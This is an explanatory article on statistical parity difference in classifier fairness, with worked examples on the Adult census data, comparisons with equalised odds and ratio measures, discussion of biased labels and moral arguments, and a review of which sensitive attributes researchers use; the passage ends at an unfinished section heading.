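# Statistical parity difference as a fairness measure when sensitive attributes are chosen by hand

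## What is statistical parity difference and how is it calculated?

Statistical parity difference (SPD) is the difference between the rates at which a classifier gives a good result to two groups of people. A classifier is a rule, usually learned by a computer from past cases, that sorts people into categories such as "lend" and "refuse". If a bank's classifier approves 45% of the women who apply and 60% of the men, the SPD between women and men is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15, or 15 percentage points against women. A value of zero means that both groups are approved at the same rate, a condition researchers call statistical parity, demographic parity, independence or group fairness. The condition is popular partly because it is easy to use. *Classification*, a chapter in the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes it as often the easiest fairness condition to work with mathematically,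 and the calculation needs only a prediction and a group for each person.

### The quantities involved

A binary classifier takes facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of schooling, and returns one of two predictions. Ŷ usually denotes the prediction, and Ŷ = 1 is the favourable outcome for the person. A dataset for training or testing a classifier also holds a label Y for each person, which records what actually happened, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or a firm hired an applicant.

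The sensitive attribute, A, is the characteristic that defines the groups whose outcomes are compared, commonly sex, race or age. The usual legal term is "protected" attribute, and US law also covers religion, disability status and place of birth.

Each group then has two rates that are easy to confuse. Its base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of the group whose label is favourable. Its selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), is the share to whom the classifier gives the favourable outcome. SPD is the difference between two selection rates:

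SPD = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Statistical parity difference ranges from −1 to 1. Its formula does not include the label Y. Replacing Ŷ with Y gives the gap in base rates, which describes the data before any classifier is trained.

### An example with the Adult data

Adult, a dataset of people from the 1994 US census, is widely used in fairness research. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Income is not something a decision-maker grants or refuses, so researchers treat the prediction "over $50,000" as a stand-in for a favourable decision. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the table has 48,842 rows, 7% of which have missing values. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists the cleaned version, without the incomplete rows, as having 45,222.

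In the cleaned table, 1,669 of the 14,695 women and 9,539 of the 30,527 men have the favourable label. The base rates are therefore 1,669 / 14,695 = 0.1136 for women and 9,539 / 30,527 = 0.3125 for men, and the gap, women minus men, is −0.199.

Suppose a classifier predicts "over $50,000" for 1,100 of the women and 7,600 of the men. The classifier is hypothetical, but its accuracy is realistic for this task.

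| | Women | Men | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 14,695 | 30,527 | 45,222 |
| Label "over $50,000" | 1,669 | 9,539 | 11,208 |
| Base rate | 11.4% | 31.2% | 24.8% |
| Prediction "over $50,000" | 1,100 | 7,600 | 8,700 |
| Selection rate | 7.5% | 24.9% | 19.2% |
| Correct among those predictions | 850 | 5,700 | 6,550 |
| True positive rate | 50.9% | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.9% | 9.1% | 6.3% |

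The SPD is 0.0749 − 0.2490 = −0.174. The classifier gives women the favourable outcome about 17 percentage points less often than men, slightly less than the gap in the labels.

### Accuracy and error rates

Unlike SPD, accuracy measures how often the predictions are correct. Here, 38,414 of the 45,222 predictions match the label, an accuracy of 84.9%. When one label is much more common than the other, even a poor classifier can have high accuracy. A classifier that predicts "at most $50,000" for everybody would be correct for 34,014 people, or 75.2%.

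For that reason researchers also look at errors separately for each label. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a favourable label who get the favourable prediction, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with an unfavourable label who get it anyway, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). Balanced accuracy combines them, and Quintanilla and Van Horebeek (2025), in *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees*, report it next to plain accuracy because the usual fairness datasets are so often lopsided:

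Balanced accuracy = ½ × (TPR + (1 − FPR))

The invented classifier has a balanced accuracy of 0.761. The constant classifier has a TPR and an FPR of zero, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as coin-flipping.

Comparing these error rates between groups gives two more fairness measures. The equal opportunity difference is the gap in TPR. Here it is about −0.088, so women who earn over $50,000 are less likely than high-earning men to be classified correctly. Equalised odds is stricter, requiring both the TPR and the FPR to be the same in every group. The FPR gap in the example is −0.071, so women who earn $50,000 or less are also less likely than men in that income range to benefit from a false positive.

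A short identity ties the error rates to SPD. Within any group,

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

If two groups share the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

SPD = (TPR − FPR) × (base rate of a − base rate of b)

If someone adjusted the invented classifier so that women and men both had the overall true and false positive rates of 58.4% and 6.3%, equalised odds would hold, but the SPD would still be 0.521 × (−0.199) = −0.104. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the user guide to an open-source Python package, describes equalised odds as stricter than demographic parity. That is misleading, because a classifier can satisfy either one and fail the other.

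The equalised odds difference combines the TPR gap and the FPR gap into one number, since a benchmark table usually has room for only one. The two standard ways to compute it are to take the larger gap or to average the two. Fairlearn takes the larger gap by default and offers the average as an option. The results are close for the invented classifier (0.088 and 0.080), but they can differ a lot. In a toy dataset of 18 people in three groups from Fairlearn's user guide, the TPR gap is 0.2 and the FPR gap is 1.0, so the equalised odds difference is 1.0 using the larger gap and 0.6 using the average.

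Le Quy and colleagues instead add the two gaps, which gives a scale from 0 to 2. AIF360, another open-source fairness toolkit, has a related measure that averages the signed gaps. A TPR gap of +0.1 and an FPR gap of −0.1 then average to zero, although the classifier treats the groups differently in both respects. When Fairlearn's developers discussed their own function on GitHub, one of them was "very surprised" that AIF360 allowed this cancelling. Equalised odds figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same rule.

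### Where the measure comes from

Calders and Verwer used the subtraction in 2010, in work on naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, describe their "discrimination score" as the share of men in the high-income class minus the share of women in it. On a 16,281-row part of Adult, the score was 0.19 in the labels and about 0.34 in the predictions of a naive Bayes classifier. Removing the sex column before training lowered it only to 0.28. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the rise to classifiers' tendency to discard rare patterns, since high-earning women are rare in these data. They attribute the difference that remained without the sex column to other columns that carry information about sex. The base-rate gap in a dataset is therefore a poor estimate of the SPD of a classifier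 trained on it, even though both are calculated the same way.

In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) formally defined the measure for both labels and predictions. In their example, a firm accepts four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants, so the score is 4/5 − 2/5 = 40%. They justified subtracting the rates by noting that the difference has a clear meaning and is the numerator in the standard statistical tests of whether two proportions differ. They conceded that similar arguments would support a ratio.

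Le Quy and colleagues credit statistical parity to Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which appeared at a conference the following year. The definition there is more general. A classifier satisfies statistical parity between two groups "up to bias ε" if the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of outcomes is at most ε. Total variation distance is half the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the absolute differences in probability. With only two outcomes, and selection rates p and q, it becomes

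½ × (|p − q| + |(1 − p) − (1 − q)|) = |p − q|

which is SPD without its sign. When ε is zero, learning a person's outcome gives no clue to the person's group. Dwork and colleagues saw the attraction of that property, but judged parity insufficient as a general notion of fairness. Their own proposal was that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly.

### Signs, groups and ratios

Sources define SPD differently, most obviously in its sign. AIF360 subtracts the selection rate of the privileged group from that of the unprivileged group, so a negative value means the unprivileged group is at a disadvantage. Kamiran and Calders, Le Quy and colleagues, and Quintanilla and Van Horebeek all subtract in the opposite order. The invented classifier therefore scores −0.174 in AIF360 and +0.174 by their formulas. IBM's *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric*, a product documentation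 page, is inconsistent about the range. It gives the range as 0.0 to 1.0 but also says that a value under 0 means higher benefits for the "monitored" group, which is roughly AIF360's unprivileged group.

Fairlearn's function subtracts the smallest selection rate among all the groups from the largest, so the result is never negative. Yardstick's *Demographic parity*, the equivalent in the R programming language, does the same. With two groups, the result is the absolute value of SPD. It doesn't show which group has the lower selection rate, so a reader also needs the rates themselves.

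With three or more groups, the convention also changes the size of the figure, even for the same predictions. In Fairlearn's toy dataset, the classifier selects 3 of the 4 people in group a, 3 of 6 in group b and 4 of 8 in group c. The largest selection rate minus the smallest is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Kamiran and Calders would instead designate one group as deprived and compare it with everyone else combined. If group b is the deprived one, the comparison group has 7 selections among 12 people, and the difference is 0.083. Fairlearn can also compare each group with the overall selection rate, here 10 of 18, which gives a largest difference of 0.19.

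Many researchers use the ratio of the two selection rates instead of their difference. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) measures parity on the Adult dataset with this ratio, which it calls "disparate impact". A smaller ratio means stronger discrimination. The four-fifths rule in US employment regulation also uses the ratio and treats a value below 0.8 as a warning sign. Fairlearn offers a version that divides the smallest selection rate by the largest, so 1 means parity.

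Difference and ratio can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders:

| Selection rates | Difference | Ratio | Ratio of refusal rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% and 4% | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 60% and 80% | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The classifier with rates of 60% and 80% is ten times as unequal as the one with 2% and 4% when measured by the difference. The second is worse when measured by the ratio, because a member of the less favoured group has only half the other group's chance of selection. The difference counts how many more people in every hundred miss out, while the ratio compares one person's chance of selection with another's. The difference is always small where selection is rare. If a classifier selects 4% of the favoured group, SPD cannot exceed 0.04 in size, even when the classifier selects nobody from the other group. An SPD of 0.02 is therefore a larger relative gap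 for a scholarship that few people win than for a loan that most people get.

The last column of the table shows a weakness of the ratio. Refusal rates of 98% and 96% are nearly equal in proportion, while 40% and 20% differ by a factor of two, so counting refusals instead of acceptances reverses the ranking. SPD only changes sign. Quintanilla and Van Horebeek therefore report both ratios. If a classifier refuses everybody, the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. They set it to 1 in that case, but remark that such a classifier achieves parity "in a less satisfactory manner".

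The Adult example shows the same disagreement in a milder form. Between the labels and the invented predictions, the gap narrows from 0.199 to 0.174, but the ratio of women's rate to men's falls from 0.36 to 0.30. The classifier could therefore count as a modest improvement on the data when measured by the difference, but it is a deterioration when measured by the ratio.

### What the user has to supply

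The user has to specify which groups these functions compare. In AIF360, `prot_attr` is the name of the sensitive attribute, `priv_group` is the value that marks the privileged group, and `pos_label` is the favourable prediction. If the user passes labels without predictions, the function returns the difference in base rates between the groups. If the user passes both, it ignores the labels.

Fairlearn requires the user to specify less. The user supplies the predictions and a column called `sensitive_features`, but does not name a privileged group because the function uses only the highest and lowest rates. The formula counts predictions of 1, so the user must first code the favourable outcome as 1. The function also takes the true labels as an input, but they do not affect the result.

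AIF360 sets both `priv_group` and `pos_label` to 1 by default. An analyst who keeps these settings will get an SPD with the wrong sign if the file codes women as 1 and men as 0. The sign will also be wrong for a lending dataset in which 1 means that the borrower defaulted. *Classification* notes that coding the undesirable outcome as the "positive" class is common when predicting loan defaults and often causes confusion. If the analyst makes both mistakes, they cancel out and the sign is correct.

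The sensitive column also has to contain usable groups. In Adult, the sex column has two values, Female and Male, so their rates can be compared directly. Le Quy and colleagues also list age as a sensitive attribute for this dataset, but age is a number. Someone has to choose a cut-off between young and old before AIF360 can subtract one group's rate from the other's. Given the raw column, Fairlearn would treat each year of age as a separate group and report the difference between the highest and lowest rates.

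## What does a value near zero show, and what does a large value show?

A classifier that rejects everyone has an SPD of zero, and on the Adult data it would still classify 75.2% of people correctly. A classifier that predicted every label correctly would have an SPD of −0.199, because its selection rates for women and men would equal their base rates. Anyone who judged fairness by SPD alone would have to prefer the first classifier, even though it has learned nothing from the data.

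The table below adds the invented classifier from the earlier example and a lottery that gives everybody a 24.8% chance of the favourable outcome. The lottery's figures are averages over many draws.

| Classifier on the Adult data | SPD | Equalised odds difference | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everybody | 0 | 0 | 75.2% |
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 62.7% |
| Invented classifier | −0.174 | 0.088 | 84.9% |
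| Perfect classifier | −0.199 | 0 | 100% |

A value near zero shows that members of the two groups receive the favourable outcome about equally often, which matters when the outcome is a loan or a job. Such a value is not evidence that the predictions are correct, or that the classifier selected suitable people within each group. A large value shows that one group receives the outcome much more often than the other. The cause could be the classifier, the data or a real difference between the groups.

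Comparing a large value with something other than zero can make it easier to interpret. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models copy skewed examples into the synthetic tables they generate. They describe a value closer to zero as fairer, but warn that SPD is sensitive to base rates. They therefore compared the SPD they got after deliberately manipulating some of the examples with the SPD they got from clean examples. The base-rate gap in the original data affects both figures, so the difference between them is better evidence of the manipulation's effect than either figure alone.

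### Equal rates for different people

Dwork and colleagues gave three examples in which parity holds but individuals are still plainly treated unfairly. In one, the most talented minority students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An employer who doesn't know this and recruits both groups from finance at equal rates gets the strongest majority candidates but the less talented minority ones. The employer has no ill will, but makes this mistake by ignoring group membership.

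In their second example, which does involve ill will, an employer deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that their poor results will later justify rejecting the whole group. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and mention a milder version that apparently occurs in practice, in which firms under audit invite enough minority candidates to interview but take less care to invite the best ones. In the third example, an advertiser shows an ad to both groups at equal rates, but in one group it picks people who are likely to be interested, and in the other, people who are very unlikely to be. Nearly all the customers then come from the first group, although exposure to the ad satisfies parity.

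Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise the more general objection that parity permits a decision-maker to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. They point out that this can happen unintentionally when there is little or no training data for one of the groups. A classifier can then match the selection rate, but it has no good way to tell which members of that group are qualified. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) adds that decision-makers can game several fairness measures, but that parity is particularly easy to game because random selection is enough to satisfy it.

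The invented classifier selects 24.9% of the men in the Adult data. If someone keeps those predictions and raises the number of selected women from 1,100 to 3,658, which is also 24.9% of the women, the SPD is zero to three decimal places, no matter which women are selected.

| Way of picking 3,658 women | High earners among them | Women's TPR | Women's FPR | Accuracy, both sexes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
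| High earners first | 1,669 | 100% | 15.3% | 82.9% |
| At random | about 415 | 24.9% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
| Only women earning $50,000 or less | 0 | 0% | 28.1% | 75.5% |

Among men the TPR is 59.8% and the FPR is 9.1%, so the problem in the third row is obvious from the error rates. Overall accuracy is much less helpful. Because men make up two-thirds of the table, picking only the wrong women still gives 75.5% accuracy, slightly better than refusing everybody.

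In the first row, 75% of the men the classifier selects are high earners, compared with only 46% of the women. This gap exists even though the selection is as good as possible, because the table contains only 1,669 women with high incomes. If this were a lending decision and only high earners repaid, the women selected would default far more often than the men. Dwork's self-fulfilling prophecy can therefore occur without a careless or hostile employer. Where base rates differ, equal selection rates can give one group a worse track record even when the decision-maker picks its members well.

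The SPD can be zero even when two groups have equal base rates and the classifier is much less accurate for one of them. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, describe a case in which half of each group deserves the favourable outcome, and the classifier is right about every member of one group and wrong about every member of the other. It selects half of each group, so the SPD is zero.

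### Why parity and equalised odds conflict

Hardt and colleagues also objected that parity can make a classifier less useful. If base rates differ, parity rules out the perfect classifier, which in their view "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". They proposed equalised odds instead because the perfect classifier always satisfies it. (*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) quantifies how much usefulness can be lost under parity.) They acknowledge that constant classifiers also satisfy equalised odds, as the first table shows, so neither a low equalised odds difference nor a low SPD proves that a classifier is useful.

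Whether a classifier can satisfy both conditions follows from the earlier identity for groups that share the same TPR and FPR:

SPD = (TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates)

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so if the base rates differ, parity requires TPR = FPR. People with an unfavourable label then get the favourable prediction as often as people with a favourable label, so the prediction carries no information about the label. Refusing everybody and the lottery are two such classifiers. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online textbook chapter, proves the same result for risk scores. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) calls it well known that the two conditions are incompatible "except in degenerate cases".

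Allowing a small nonzero SPD does not help much. Suppose a classifier on Adult satisfies equalised odds exactly, and its developer accepts an SPD of up to 0.05 in absolute value. Since the base-rate gap is 0.199, TPR can exceed FPR by at most 0.25. This limits balanced accuracy to about 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the invented classifier.

The proof depends on the label being binary. Suppose there are three grades, and a classifier selects 20% of people graded poor, 50% of those graded fair and 80% of those graded good, regardless of group. If half of one group is graded poor and half good, while everyone in the other group is graded fair, both groups have a selection rate of 50%. The classifier satisfies parity and the three-grade version of equalised odds, and its predictions are still informative. Most fairness benchmarks use binary labels, however, so the conflict applies to them.

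Because of this conflict, Fairlearn's user guide is wrong to call equalised odds stricter than parity. It says that equalised odds requires equal true and false positive rates in addition to predictions that are independent of group membership. If that were right, every classifier that satisfied equalised odds would also satisfy parity. But the perfect classifier on Adult fails parity, as does every other informative classifier that satisfies equalised odds on those data. Conversely, all three ways of picking women in the table above satisfy parity and fail equalised odds. The guide's description is correct only when base rates are equal. The identity then gives an SPD of zero for any classifier that satisfies equalised odds, while a classifier can satisfy parity and still make different errors in each group, as in Yeom and Tschantz's example.

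The identity also limits how large the SPD can be under equalised odds. TPR − FPR cannot exceed 1 in size, so the SPD cannot be larger than the base-rate gap. Yeom and Tschantz prove this for outcomes with any number of categories. An SPD that exceeds the base-rate gap on the same data therefore proves that the classifier's error rates differ between the groups. The naive Bayes classifier that Kamishima and colleagues trained on part of Adult had an SPD of about 0.34 where the labels differed by 0.19, so its error rates must have differed. A smaller SPD does not show whether the error rates are equal. The invented classifier's SPD is within the gap, and its error rates still differ.

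Among classifiers that satisfy equalised odds, an SPD further from zero goes with better predictions. The version of the invented classifier with equal error rates had an SPD of −0.104. If its developers improved it until it made no mistakes, while keeping the error rates equal, the SPD would move to −0.199.

### Why the rates differ

Two classifiers can have the same SPD for reasons that most people would judge very differently. Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios to make this precise. In one, the most accurate score combines a relevant fact, such as a driving record, with the applicant's group or a stand-in for it, such as the languages spoken at home. Group membership itself raises or lowers the score, which looks like profiling. In the other, the score is the applicant's wealth, which directly determines the chance of repaying a loan and happens to differ between groups.

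Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that group, label and score have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. If a lender accepts everyone with a score above zero, the selection rates are about 92% and 8% in both, giving an SPD of 0.84. An audit based on SPD therefore could not separate profiling by group from reliance on wealth. The researchers acknowledge that their own measure also fails here, because any measure that uses only predictions, labels and groups has the same value in both scenarios. To tell the scenarios apart, an analyst has to know what the columns mean and make assumptions about what causes what.

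Splitting the data by one more column can change the result. In the standard example, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, men who applied were more likely to get in than women. But according to Fairlearn's guide, when researchers looked at each department separately, only four of the 85 showed a bias against women and six showed a bias against men. Women had tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. *Group Fairness Metrics* reports that women did better than men in every programme, but that cannot be right if four departments were biased against women.

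Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A university with two invented departments shows how it works:

| | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department 1 | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 124 (62%) |
| Department 2 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 176 (22%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |

Subtracting men's admission rate from women's gives an SPD of −0.22 for the university and +0.02 for each department. If the university raised women's rate by the same number of percentage points in both departments to bring their overall rate up to 52%, it would admit 84% of women and still 60% of men in the first department, and 44% of women and still 20% of men in the second.

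Conditional parity is a version of parity for cases like this. It requires equal selection rates among people who share the same value of a control feature W, here the department:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, W = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, W = w) for every value w

The hard part is choosing W. *Group Fairness Metrics* gives the example of women who earn less than men on average, partly because many of them work fewer hours. Equalising total income would mean paying women more per hour than men, so the chapter suggests comparing people who work similar hours. That is reasonable if women chose their hours freely, but less so if employers refuse them full-time work, because controlling for hours then leaves part of the unfairness out of the measure. Similarly, the Berkeley data largely clear the departments of favouring men, but they do not explain why the departments that women preferred had fewer places per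 applicant.

At the extreme, an analyst can choose the label itself as the control feature W, which makes conditional parity the same as equalised odds. Reporting equalised odds means accepting any difference in rates that the labels account for, whereas an analyst who reports plain SPD accepts no justification for a difference.

A control feature can also make a disparity look worse. *Group Fairness Metrics* includes a synthetic hiring dataset in which a classifier selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants, so the largest difference is 0.12. Among applicants with the lowest score on a job-related test, the largest difference is only 0.04. Among those with the highest score it is 0.33, where the classifier selects 56% of the men, 35% of the women and 23% of the non-binary applicants. Test scores therefore don't explain the overall gap, although the chapter cautions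 that only 22 non-binary applicants have the highest score. The difference is small among the lowest scorers mostly because the classifier selects so few of them, though the chapter describes the disparity there as much lower. The ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest varies much less, from 0.53 among the lowest scorers to 0.41 among the highest.

### When the labels are biased

When Hardt and colleagues defend the perfect classifier, they assume that the label is what the decision-maker wants to know, but often it isn't. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers train these models on recorded reoffending, which depends on whether the police catch the person, and there is evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime.

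Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch two-thirds of the reoffenders in the first group and one-third in the second. The recorded reoffending rates are then 20% and 10%. A classifier that predicted the records perfectly would have an accuracy of 100% and an equalised odds difference of zero, but it would label 80% of the first group and 90% of the second as safe to release, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Of the three measures, only the SPD, at −0.10, indicates a problem.

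The best argument for parity is that SPD uses no labels. Equalised odds, equal opportunity and accuracy all use them, so any bias in the labels affects those measures. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity where flawed or biased measurement has made the labels untrustworthy. But unreliable labels do not by themselves show that the correct difference is zero. In the example, zero is correct because both groups reoffend at 30%, which nobody would know in practice.

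Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, make this missing assumption explicit. They distinguish the qualities a decision-maker would like to base a decision on from the data available. For example, a college might want applicants with grit but have only a survey in which applicants rate themselves. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so any claim about fairness depends on an assumption about how the data relate to them. One assumption, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that the data are essentially accurate. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially the same in the qualities that matter, and differences in the data come from elsewhere. As a possible example of such differences, they cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college entrance test, functioned differently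 for African-American students.

They define discrimination as a decision process distorting the differences between groups more than the differences within them. They prove that methods that equalise outcomes between groups avoid this if the groups really are equal, a result that follows almost directly from the assumption. If the assumption is false, they explain, members of the group better suited to the task receive worse decisions than less suitable members of the other group, and equalising the outcomes is itself discriminatory.

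Yeom and Tschantz use the same framework to compare parity with equalised odds. They are concerned with disparity amplification, where a classifier produces a larger difference between groups than the true qualities justify. If the groups are equal, only parity avoids it. If the labels are accurate, equalised odds avoids it and also allows a perfect classifier. If the labels are biased, a classifier can satisfy equalised odds and still amplify the disparity, as in the reoffending example.

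Both assumptions are extreme, and Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either holds in practice. As a compromise, they suggest assuming that a fraction α of the gap in the labels corresponds to a real difference, and allowing an SPD of at most α times that gap. Setting α to 0 requires parity, and setting it to 1 allows an SPD as large as the gap. The invented Adult classifier has an SPD of magnitude 0.174 and the gap is 0.199, so it passes only if α is at least 0.875. Anyone who thinks that more than an eighth of the income gap does not reflect a real difference in whatever income is a proxy for should therefore object to the classifier. The value of α can't be determined from the data, but arguing about whether it is nearer 0.2 or 0.9 seems more productive than arguing about whether SPD is the right measure.

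Parity is also only a partial remedy for biased labels. It equalizes the share of each group that the classifier selects, but a classifier trained on biased labels may still select the wrong people within each group.

### Equal access as an aim in itself

Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal". In this reading, the groups may differ in ability at the time of the decision, but the decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside the groups' control, such as the quality of local schools. A college that sees admissions as a social equaliser could therefore admit applicants from different class backgrounds at about the same rate. The mathematics is the same under both readings, so Friedler and colleagues use a single axiom.

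Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) argue in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that the philosophical case is different. They distinguish between the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop, and the measurements a decision-maker sees. In an example they borrow from the computer scientist Reuben Binns, women have worse repayment records than men. This could be because lenders were more lenient when men paid late, in which case the records are a biased measurement of people who are equally good at repaying. Or it may be because women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. In that case the records are accurate, and any injustice lies in the circumstances behind them.

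From this they build what they consider the most plausible moral rule for parity. A decision-maker should use parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and the difference in the data comes from biased measurement or unjust circumstances. They then argue that these conditions are neither sufficient nor necessary for using parity.

The first counterexample is a painful congenital disorder that pollution makes more likely. Because of discrimination, mothers in one group can only afford to live near chemical factories, so the disorder is more common among their children. A treatment before birth cures it but causes a migraine about once a month, and a test predicts the disorder perfectly. If doctors follow the test, the disadvantaged group will receive the treatment more often, which violates parity. The rule calls for parity here because the groups have equal potential and the cause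 of the difference is unjust. But equalising the rates would mean leaving a sick child untreated or giving a healthy one migraines, so nobody has a reason to want any decision other than the accurate one.

The example works, but it differs from most uses of SPD. SPD treats the outcome as favourable to whoever receives it, while this treatment is good only for those who need it. Hertweck and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a place at a university that is too demanding can harm a student, and that parole may not benefit someone who reoffends and returns to prison with a longer record. That is true of some applicants, but most people refused a bank loan would still rather have had it, so they have a complaint that the healthy child lacks.

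The second counterexample supports parity where the rule does not. After a flood, an algorithm decides where to send rescue drones. One group lives mostly in the city and the other mostly in the suburbs, because people have a mild and innocent preference for neighbours like themselves. A drone is more likely to save someone where people live close together, so an algorithm that maximises rescues makes city residents perhaps ten times as likely to survive. The data are accurate and no injustice caused the settlement pattern. Hertweck and colleagues nevertheless argue that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, and that the chance of rescue should not depend on group. They admit that this case is less conclusive than the first, and would accept a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved.

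The drone case is the clearest example of a reason for parity that is unrelated to faulty labels. It also shows that SPD depends heavily on which outcome is counted. Sending the same number of drones per person to both groups would give an SPD of zero for drones, but people in the suburbs would still be less likely to survive, because each drone sent there is less likely to find someone. Since the argument is for equal chances of rescue, an analyst would have to count rescues.

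Dwork and colleagues criticize parity but describe a commercial situation in which they would impose it. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores. An equal number of people from the majority have low scores. A lender shows everyone with a low score an advertisement for a loan on worse terms, which seems defensible. But a lender who wanted to avoid the minority could replace that advertisement with an openly hostile one. This would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, while treating people with similar credit scores alike.

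Simply requiring equal rates here would push the lender to treat everyone the same, regardless of credit score. Dwork and colleagues suggest instead matching members of the minority to members of the majority, so that the two groups match overall and similar people within the minority get similar matches. Each minority member then receives the treatment that the lender chose for the matched majority members. The result satisfies parity within a chosen tolerance. The lender cannot fill the quota by deliberately picking the wrong people, because similar members of the minority still get similar treatment.

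## Which sensitive attributes do researchers choose, and how does the choice change the result?

Researchers most often choose sex or race, and they usually reduce race to two groups before calculating an SPD. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) found this pattern in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, a review of 142 papers on fair classification from 2014 to mid-2021. The papers used 36 tabular datasets in total. Most papers used several, so Simson and colleagues counted each pairing of a paper with a dataset as one experiment, which gave 280 experiments. They could identify, or at least guess, the sensitive attributes in 233 of these.

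### What the law covers and what the data contain

For comparison, Simson and colleagues compiled a list of attributes from eight legal sources. Six are international human rights documents, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the African Charter. The other two are US lending rules and EU hiring rules.

All eight sources cover religion or belief in some wording, but none of the 36 datasets has a column for it. Five sources cover disability, but only three datasets contain anything about disability or health, and no experiment used that information as a sensitive attribute. Only four sources name age, yet Le Quy and colleagues list it as a sensitive attribute for five of the 15 datasets in their survey. They list sex or gender for 12 and race for seven.

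Privacy law explains some of these choices. The EU's data protection regulation restricts the use of data on religion and health, and US disability law limits what employers may ask. Many censuses leave out religion, as does the US law that requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' characteristics to help detect discrimination. Simson and colleagues add that disability covers such varied conditions that researchers may avoid it for fear of oversimplifying.

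Researchers also neglect wealth and social class, but privacy does not explain this because these attributes are more often available. Simson and colleagues suggest that people tend to see wealth as earned, and so as a fair basis for treating people differently. Wealth also tends to be used for something else in the data already. It is an input in credit scoring, and income is the label in Adult. If an analyst used the label as the sensitive attribute, the selection rates of the two groups would be the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so the SPD would be TPR − FPR. For the invented Adult classifier that is 0.52, and reducing it to zero would make the predictions useless. An analyst who wants to study poverty therefore needs a dataset with a different label.

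Race can't reliably stand in for religion in US data, even though many religious communities are ethnically homogeneous. The US government classifies people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white, so an SPD for race would place many of the people who face anti-Muslim discrimination in the group that researchers normally treat as privileged.

### Has practice changed?

Simson and colleagues' main sample ended in 2021, so they also checked 2023 papers from ICML, a general machine learning conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They found isolated experiments on sexual orientation, property and disability, but still none on religion.

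Adult remained the most popular dataset, with 13 uses. Folktables, a newer collection drawn from US census surveys, had 10, and COMPAS had eight. The COMPAS dataset contains scores that a commercial tool of the same name gave to people in Broward County, Florida. US courts use the tool to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the dataset for a 2016 investigation into racial bias.

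Simson and colleagues conclude that practice had largely stayed the same apart from the arrival of Folktables. That seems right for attributes, but the choice of datasets changed more than they suggest. Adult and COMPAS together accounted for 55% of uses up to 2021 and 33% in 2023. Some of the fall may be because the 2023 sample also included other kinds of data and other tasks.

More recent evidence mostly concerns datasets. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, write that the field still relies on a narrow set of benchmarks such as Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a table of 1,000 loans from the 1970s. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) finds that Adult and German Credit are the most common datasets in the literature it reviews. Neither has a column for religion, so researchers cannot use them to measure disparities between religious groups.

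FairGround, introduced in a 2025 paper, gives researchers a wider choice of datasets and sensitive attributes. It collects 44 datasets, with notes on the sensitive attributes in each, and yields 136 combinations of a dataset with one attribute or a pair of attributes. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States, so the collection is still far from representative of the world.

### The reasons researchers give

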